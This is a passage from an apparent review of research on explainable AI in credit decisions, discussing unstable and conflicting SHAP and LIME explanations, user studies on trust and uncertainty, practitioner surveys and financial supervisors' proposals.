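One of Alice's five SHAP runs ranked her existing credit lines second among the reasons for her refusal, while the other four left them out of the top three. If the bank had fixed the seed behind that run, she would have received the same list every time she asked, with no sign that it was unusual. The explainer would also have scored perfectly on a test of rerun stability.

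Fixing the seed makes errors harder to notice but no less common. In the earlier example, the explainer put income and debt in the wrong order 24% of the time, so on average 240 of 1,000 such applicants would get the wrong leading reason, with or without a fixed seed. Without one, an applicant given the wrong reason has a 76% chance of getting the right one on a second run, and so of noticing a problem, whereas a fixed seed repeats the mistake. If the seed also gives every applicant the same background records, one unlucky draw could result in the wrong reason for most of the 1,000.

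Fixing the random seed may not make the output repeatable. Hwang and colleagues report that Kernel SHAP's seed for sampling feature combinations had no effect when there were too many combinations to try them all.

### Showing uncertainty or suppressing it

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested two ways of handling uncertain explanations. Their system used five chemical measurements to predict the quality of red wines on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, were uncertain because of instrument error.

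The first method shows the uncertainty. It varies the two measurements at random within their margins of error, recomputes the LIME attributions each time and reports the spread, for example as −0.1 ± 1.0. The second method suppresses the uncertain features by adding a penalty when LIME fits its linear model g to the predictor f. It minimises

Σ c(x) × [f(x) − g(x)]² + λ × Σ (σᵢwᵢ)²

where c(x) is the weight of variation x, wᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, σᵢ is the uncertainty of its measurement, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature with no measurement error escapes the penalty, so LIME moves some of the attribution from uncertain features to certain ones. For one wine, the attributions changed as follows.

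| Property | Ordinary | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The predictor still depends on alcohol as much as before, so the suppressed chart understates alcohol's influence. Wang, Zhang and Lim justify this by arguing that a suppressed explanation should match what the predictor would do with the true measurement, whereas an ordinary one should match what it does with the noisy measurement. In simulations, they compared the suppressed explanation's average error under noise with the ordinary explanation's error without noise. The worse the ordinary explanation fitted the predictor, the more often the suppressed one did better. They also tried retraining the predictor to depend less on uncertain measurements. This removes much of the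 mismatch but changes the predictor, so the argument that explaining doesn't reduce accuracy no longer applies.

#### Twelve interviews

Wang, Zhang and Lim then watched 12 people, nearly all students, judge one or two wines each using different versions of the chart. Many found the displayed uncertainty helpful, but they used it in ways the designers hadn't planned. One participant concluded that the system was less certain than it had seemed, although the uncertainty of the overall score had been on screen throughout and hadn't changed. Another believed that a low vinegar reading should count in a wine's favour. When she saw −0.1 ± 1.0, she took the upper end of the range and raised her own estimate by one point.

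Most participants liked the suppressed charts, though some were confused that the attributions no longer matched what they had learned about wine. One person found a suppressed chart more useful when it also showed the remaining uncertainty, but trusted it less, saying, "I can't fully trust the machine".

#### The experiment

In the main experiment, 131 online workers decided whether to accept or reject wines near the cut-off score of 50. Each person used two of five versions of the system, one of which had no explanations, and judged 15 wines with each. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree".

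| Chart | Trust | Right decisions out of 15 | Time per wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.35 | 12.6 | 15.3 s |
| Uncertainty shown | no reliable change | 12.0 | 18.3 s |
| Suppressed | 1.92 | 13.9 | no reliable change |
| Suppressed, remainder shown | 1.87 | 13.6 | no reliable change |

Showing people the uncertainty made them take about 20% longer and had no reliable effect on their trust or decisions. Suppressing the uncertainty raised trust, and people made significantly more correct decisions with the suppressed chart that didn't show the remaining uncertainty than with the ordinary chart.

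The gain in decisions is less impressive than it looks, because every prediction in the experiment was on the right side of the cut-off. Someone who always agreed with the system would have got all 15 wines right, so the number of right decisions measures how often people followed the system. If 5 of the 15 predictions had been wrong and people had followed those just as readily, the gain from suppression would have been about 0.4 right decisions instead of 1.3. Wang, Zhang and Lim themselves expect suppressed explanations to produce misplaced trust when the system is wrong.

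When shown the uncertainty, people who said they tolerate uncertainty well gave scores about 2.1 points away from the system's, compared with 3.6 points for the others. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that disclosing uncertainty can weaken some people's reliance on the system without affecting that of others.

All of this uncertainty came from the measurements, and Wang, Zhang and Lim explicitly excluded the explainer's instability. An unreliable alcohol reading makes the prediction doubtful and is a good reason to give alcohol less weight. But when SHAP's attribution for Alice's savings changes between runs, the bank still knows exactly how much she has saved, and the prediction stays the same. Suppressing savings for that reason would hide a feature the classifier may depend on heavily.

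Explanations that give a range can increase people's reliance on a system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which say what would have to be different for the prediction to change. People relied on the system significantly more when these explanations gave an interval of values than when they had no explanation. With single values, the increase wasn't significant. The benefit of intervals disappeared when the researchers hid key features. These intervals tell people which values would change the outcome, which is more useful to them than knowing how much an attribution varies.

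### Adding an argument against the prediction

A designer can show users an argument for the opposite prediction instead of attaching a margin of error to an explanation. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* by asking 178 people to classify hotel reviews as real or fake. The main classifier was right on 87% of test reviews. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the researchers made sure the classifier was wrong on 8 of them.

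One group saw the classifier's prediction with the supporting words highlighted by LIME. Another group saw the same, then a second classifier's opposite prediction and the words supporting it. The last column of the table below is derived from the other two.

| Shown | Accuracy of people's decisions | Followed wrong predictions | Followed right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | 59.3% | 60.6% | 73% |
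| Supporting and dissenting explanations | 57.6% | 49.1% | 62% |

The dissenting explanation clearly reduced over-reliance. Accuracy fell slightly, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. People who saw the dissenting explanation also reported the least trust. But their willingness to follow correct predictions fell almost as much as their willingness to follow wrong ones, so they seem to have become more sceptical in general rather than better at spotting mistakes.

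General scepticism did little harm here because the classifier was wrong on 40% of the reviews. If it had been right 87% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen from about 68% to 61%. The two classifiers disagreed on only about a tenth of the test reviews, so dissent would normally be rare. However, Reingold and colleagues propose ways to produce it on demand, such as training a neural network on a single review until the network's prediction flips. This worked for roughly 80% of reviews, and the network remained about 88% accurate overall. If a designer can produce a dissent for almost any case, the dissent is weak evidence that the original prediction is wrong.

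It's also unclear which part of the treatment mattered. A third group saw the main classifier's own evidence for both answers, and followed its wrong predictions 59.5% of the time, about as often as people who saw only the supporting evidence. Reingold and colleagues can't tell whether the effect came from the second classifier's different words or just from the framing. No group saw the second prediction without its explanation, so learning that another model disagreed could account for the whole effect. Alice wouldn't learn of any such disagreement from her two lists, because both explain the same refusal.

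### Telling people about a system's limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, came closer to disclosing instability. They asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI system that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in it.

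Before the task, the researchers gave each of five groups a different introduction. They told the limitation group that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the predictions and the explanations, even though the skin lesion is the same. The warning did not cover differences between reruns on the same photograph. The table gives each group's estimated trust on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ratings of trust and trustworthiness.

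| Introduction | Trust in the predictions |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.67 |
| Confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
| One of each | 0.71 |
| One of each, plus the limitation | 0.73 |

The people who were told about the limitation trusted the predictions most, and significantly more than those who had seen no examples. But their trust was only 0.02 higher than that of the group that differed only in not getting the warning. That gap is well within chance, so the result doesn't show that admitting a weakness raises trust. The warning may have had no effect, but there is no sign that it lowered trust.

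Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's trust and the system's performance on the photographs they had seen. They used six measures of performance, and the limitation group differed significantly from the no-examples group on three of them. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system no longer differed once the researchers accounted for participants' prior attitudes.

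The photographs people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer from this that people noticed how good the predictions were. Part of the effect is arithmetic, however. Someone who notices nothing and keeps their trust at 0.70 is 0.05 away from the system's accuracy on a set where it is 75% accurate, and 0.20 away on a set where it is 50% accurate. The photographs explained only about 6% of the variation in trust. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

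### Keeping explanations coherent over time

*Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes four ways for an AI system to meet the kind of expectation that people form from each other's explanations. For example, if someone says they prefer sausages to poultry, others expect them to choose sausages next time.

| Strategy | What the system does | Effect on the classifier |
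|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Points out that a new decision or explanation seems to conflict with an earlier one | None |
| Explain | Also says why the cases differ, for instance by citing a training example that lies between them | None |
| Constrain | Uses earlier explanations as constraints in training, for instance through artificial examples that agree with them | Retrained |
| Ensure | Applies an earlier explanation as the decision rule for similar cases | Overridden for those cases |

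The last strategy saves explanations as "patches" and reuses them to make later decisions. When a new application arrives, the system checks whether it is close enough to one that it has already explained. If so, it uses that explanation, such as LIME's linear model, as the decision rule. If not, it runs the classifier, explains the result and saves the explanation as a new patch. Designers must decide what counts as close, and what to do when overlapping patches give different decisions.

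Dix and colleagues didn't test these designs on users. The designs mainly address different inputs and retrained models, and the researchers left instability for the same input to a future paper. If the strategies were applied to random variation, a system built to explain inconsistencies might attribute one to a plausible difference between two applicants when the real cause was a new sample of background records. The patches would preserve whichever explanation came first, as a fixed seed does, and would then use it to decide other people's applications. The accuracy of those decisions would depend on the explanation's fidelity.

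### Whether to disclose variation between runs

One argument for disclosure is that if another run would give Alice different reasons, she should have less confidence in the ones she got, and she can't adjust her confidence without knowing about the variation. Hwang and colleagues say that practitioners should treat a single SHAP result as one draw from a distribution, not as authoritative.

The argument against telling users that an explanation is uncertain is that they may not be able to use the information. The wine experiment found that it slowed people down and found no benefit. In the experiment's pilot study, many lay users couldn't learn to read plots of the full distribution, so Wang, Zhang and Lim replaced the plots with plus-or-minus figures. Even those figures led one interviewee to doubt the overall score. A similar misunderstanding at a bank would make people distrust a prediction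 that is the same on every run.

Another view is that telling users an explanation is uncertain is the wrong approach. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) favours the first kind. It cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and it recommends making users ask why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it. That could help a loan officer who knows something about the applicant, but it wouldn't reveal that SHAP's list was partly due to chance.

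Much of this disagreement depends on who is reading and what they have to decide. Alice wants to know what to change before she applies again. If the bank told her that her savings made the top three in only three runs out of five, she would know not to rely on them alone. A loan officer deciding whether she will repay learns nothing from the same figures, and may wrongly conclude that the prediction is unreliable. The wording also matters. Hwang and colleagues point out that people can't tell from a standard deviation across runs whether the variation is substantial, whereas anyone can understand "three runs out of five".

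Wang, Zhang and Lim recommend reducing uncertainty before showing it. A bank can reduce variation between runs by drawing more samples, which, unlike suppression, doesn't distort the explanation. It would then have less uncertainty to disclose, and for many applicants the disclosure would mostly confirm the reasons they had already received.

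## Interviews and surveys on conflicting explanations and on accuracy against transparency

Drawing more samples makes one explainer's results more consistent between runs, but it doesn't make LIME's explanations match SHAP's. A bank that uses both can get two stable but conflicting lists of reasons for the same refusal, and someone has to decide which to believe.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicting explanations. All of them worked for American technology or financial companies and used explainers such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the explainers disagree. These interviews are more useful for learning what practitioners mean by disagreement than for estimating how common it is, because the sample excluded people who rarely use explainers.

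Of the interviewees, 21 said two explanations disagree if their top features differ, 19 if they conflict on the direction of a feature's effect, and 18 if they order the top features differently. Sixteen mentioned the relative order of two specific features they care about. One of them checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals, and considers it a disagreement if two explainers give opposite answers.

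### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only the top k features of each explanation, and the last two compare the order of any set of features the user chooses. Suppose LIME and SHAP explain the same loan refusal as follows, where a plus sign means the feature pushes towards refusal.

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1st, + | 1st, − |
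| Debt | 2nd, + | 3rd, + |
| Income | 3rd, − | 5th, − |
| Savings | 4th, − | 2nd, − |
| Length of loan | 5th, + | 4th, + |

With k = 3, and all five features for the last two measures, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes (age, debt) | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank (age) | 1/3 |
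| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign (debt) | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order (7 of 10) | 0.7 |

The two explanations therefore agree fairly well or not at all, depending on the measure. An applicant would probably care most about the signs, since her age is a reason to refuse her in one list and a reason to lend to her in the other.

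### How often explainers disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explainers, which make 15 possible pairs. Two of the explainers, LIME and Kernel SHAP, are model-agnostic, meaning they don't need access to the inside of the model. The other four need that access because they use gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's output changes as each input changes. Only one of the 15 pairs therefore consists of two model-agnostic methods.

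The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, which took 2,000 samples for the two tabular datasets. The remaining variation therefore came mostly from differences between explanation methods rather than from rerunning the same one.

One of the tabular datasets was COMPAS, which has seven facts about each criminal defendant. For a neural network trained on it, most of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated rankings of these facts, but only for some defendants. In those cases, one explainer tended to rank near the top what the other ranked near the bottom.

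Feature agreement on COMPAS was higher, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets must share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and two explainers that picked features at random would average 0.71. Pairwise rank agreement, which was also fairly high, would average 0.5 for random rankings.

Disagreement was as strong or stronger on the German credit data, where the researchers used 20 features. It was severe for a classifier that sorts news articles by topic. For each text, the researchers compared each explainer's list of the 11 most important words. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank in both lists.

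On photographs, agreement between explanation methods varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods ranked individual pixels, and two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. These figures show that the amount of disagreement depends on what the methods rank. Because a photograph has far more pixels than regions, the higher correlation doesn't show that LIME and Kernel SHAP are better methods.

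Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity, because complex models are harder to approximate. They also thought that more features might make it worse. But in a later test on four tabular datasets with 7 to 128 features, they saw no drastic change overall, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

#### Disagreement without error

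Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are right. Suppose a score is 3a + b, and for one applicant a is 1 and b is 10. The plain gradient assigns an importance of 3 to a and 1 to b. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so it assigns 3 to a and 10 to b. The plain gradient correctly shows that the score is more sensitive to a, and Gradient × Input correctly shows that b contributes more to this applicant's total. These two methods disagreed strongly and consistently on the COMPAS dataset.

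This makes the word "disagreement" somewhat misleading. Some of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured arise because the methods compute different things, so improving the explainers would not remove them. But that distinction doesn't help a user who doesn't know what each method computes.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In the second part of their study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people online to compare conflicting explanations. Twelve worked in industry as data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the other 13 were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. According to the final version of the study, 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the two samples aren't independent.

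Each participant saw five pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same COMPAS prediction by a neural network. Participants had to assume that the prediction was correct. They said how much the two charts agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, which one they would rely on.

In 68% of responses, people said that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers chose the cases. According to the main text, they chose cases that showed various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the case where the two rankings were most alike for each pair of explainers. If the appendix is right, 68% would understate the disagreement. Either way, the figure doesn't estimate how often practitioners encounter conflicting explanations at work.

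When people saw explanations disagree, 38% of their answers were "it depends". Otherwise they tended to favour certain methods, choosing Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it and Gradient × Input in only 7%. Their reasons fell into three main groups.

| Reason for relying on one explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has a better theory behind it, or is newer or more stable | 33% |
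| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data | 23% |

Only the second reason requires looking at the explanation, and it is risky because an explanation that looks sensible can mislead people, as it did Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students. Practitioners who pick whichever chart looks sensible will tend to discard the charts that reveal a fault. One participant, however, took the prominence of age and race in a chart as a sign of biased data.

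The first group of reasons includes the only direct evidence here that instability makes experts trust an explainer less. One participant rejected a method because "gradient explanations are more unstable". Yet Kernel SHAP, the participants' favourite, also varies between runs when it has to sample. Participants saw only one chart from each method, so their comments on stability were based on the methods' reputations or their own experience.

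Some methods are preferable for sound theoretical reasons. For example, SHAP values have been proved to be the only ones with certain properties. But the proof doesn't establish whether those properties matter for a user's decision. One participant gave a more useful answer, that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare a case with a baseline or understand how the model behaves close to that case.

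#### How many had a principled method

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they deal with conflicting explanations in their own work. Of the 19 who had used explainers at work and answered, 14 had come across them. Three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

Of those 14, seven had a personal rule, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve a conflict. Only the remaining two described anything like a principled method, which was to use a measure such as fidelity.

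The study's summary combines the first two groups and reports that 86% of responses (12 of 14 people) involved arbitrary rules or no answer. Even if these people had been a random sample of practitioners, which they weren't, the share of practitioners with a principled method could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The result shows that competent users can lack a principled method, which testing explainers alone wouldn't reveal. We would need a survey of several hundred practitioners to tell whether most practitioners lack one.

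Even the two who would measure fidelity might not get a clear answer. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares fidelity measures on tabular classifiers and observes that having so many still leaves users unsure how to proceed.

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found very high disagreement between methods that tell people what would have to change for a different outcome. Because there is no agreed method, a malicious user could choose among them to include or leave out particular features.

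*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes preventing the conflict during training by adding agreement between explainers to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. Like ExpO, this changes the classifier and could affect its accuracy. Agreement also doesn't show that the explanations are right, since two explainers can agree on a wrong explanation.

These interviews and surveys don't measure trust in the classifier. Krishna and colleagues told people the prediction was correct, then asked which explanation they would rely on. The interviewee who wouldn't trust a loan denial if bankruptcy counted against the denial was describing a likely reaction. Only an experiment that varies the explanations and records what people do can test such a claim. In Wang and Yin's loan experiments, people's behaviour didn't match what they said about trust.

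### Choosing between an accurate system and a transparent one

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, most of them in the UK, to choose an AI system for an organisation. System A was right in 75% of cases and fully transparent, System B was right in 85% and partly transparent, and System C was right in 95% and not transparent.

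The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four uses: predicting an eye disease from scans, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. The published averages imply that about a third of participants chose each system. The table gives the shares for each use, calculated from the study's regression model and averaged over its other experimental conditions.

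| Use | A: 75% accurate, transparent | B: 85%, partly transparent | C: 95%, not transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Hiring | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Credit | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Criminal justice | 35% | 34% | 31% |

People preferred accuracy more in medicine than in any of the other three uses. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in credit. Hunsicker and colleagues describe this as a probability 1.88 times as high, but the model's shares for System C, 43% in medicine and 29% in credit, differ by a factor of only 1.5. Together, the uses and the other experimental conditions account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

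One of those conditions was whether people read that a system was right 95% of the time or wrong 5% of the time. The wording did not significantly affect which system they chose, but people who read about accuracy reported slightly more trust in it, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Self-reported trust can therefore depend on the wording of a manual, even when the classifier and its explanations stay the same.

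The choice was also much starker than most real ones. System A was 20 percentage points less accurate than System C, whereas Bell and colleagues found an overall gap of less than one point between their best black box and a readable model. If a third of people would accept 20 more errors in every 100 cases for transparency, more would presumably accept one, though the study didn't test smaller gaps.

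Each participant was randomly assigned a use to consider, so the difference between medicine and credit is good evidence that the setting affects people's choices. It is weaker evidence about what a hospital or a bank would do, because participants made one hypothetical choice in about two minutes and faced no consequences. Hunsicker and colleagues point out that professional buyers have more information, time and responsibility.

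#### Would an unstable explanation count as transparency?

Developers offer post-hoc explainers to avoid this choice by adding reasons to System C, but the study did not include that option. Hunsicker and colleagues argue that explainers don't fully resolve the trade-off, partly because the explanations need validation.

Nobody asked the participants whether a list of reasons that changes from run to run would satisfy them, and the answer probably depends on why they wanted transparency. Someone who wants to feel that they understand a decision might be content with one SHAP list if they never see a different one for the same decision. The study measured roughly this feeling, with statements such as "I could understand why something happened". Participants scored about three quarters of a point higher for each step from C to A in the transparency of the system they had chosen, but they gave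 these ratings without using the system.

Someone who has to justify a refusal needs a stable explanation. If a loan officer tells Alice that the size of the loan counted against her, and the explainer's next run puts her savings at the top of the list, the officer can't honestly present either as the bank's main reason. An unstable explainer may still be useful to someone checking whether a classifier uses race, because a feature that ranks high in several runs deserves investigation even if it doesn't appear in all of them.

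A survey could test this directly by adding a fourth system that is 95% accurate and comes with explanations. Some participants would be told that the main reason stays the same in nine runs out of ten, and others that it stays the same in five out of ten. If the second group chose the fourth system less often, the result would show how much participants value stability, in the same terms as accuracy. This would still be a stated preference, and people using the system might not notice or care about the difference.

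### What financial supervisors have proposed

Bank supervisors also have a say in this choice. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss how supervisors should treat AI models that are hard to explain. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, but the proposals are their own and are not binding.

They list "instability and sensitivity" among the limitations of explainability techniques such as LIME and SHAP. They mean sensitivity to changes in the input, whereas Alice's problem was that an identical application received different explanations.

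They suggest that supervisors might require several explainers to meet the needs of different readers, such as customers and auditors, because one may not be informative enough for a complex model. But a bank that runs several explainers on every refusal is likely to find that some of them conflict, and would need a rule for deciding which reasons to give the applicant. Few of the practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues questioned had such a rule.

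Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also accept that explainability may sometimes have to give way to performance. They would first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model is clearly and significantly better, a supervisor could allow it even though it falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations, provided the bank adds safeguards.

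One of those proposed safeguards is frequent testing of the model's outputs for stability and repeatability. A frozen credit classifier gives Alice the same 94% risk every time, so it would pass a test of repeated runs on her application even if her list of reasons changed between runs. To detect such changes, a supervisor would have to require banks to rerun the explainer as well.
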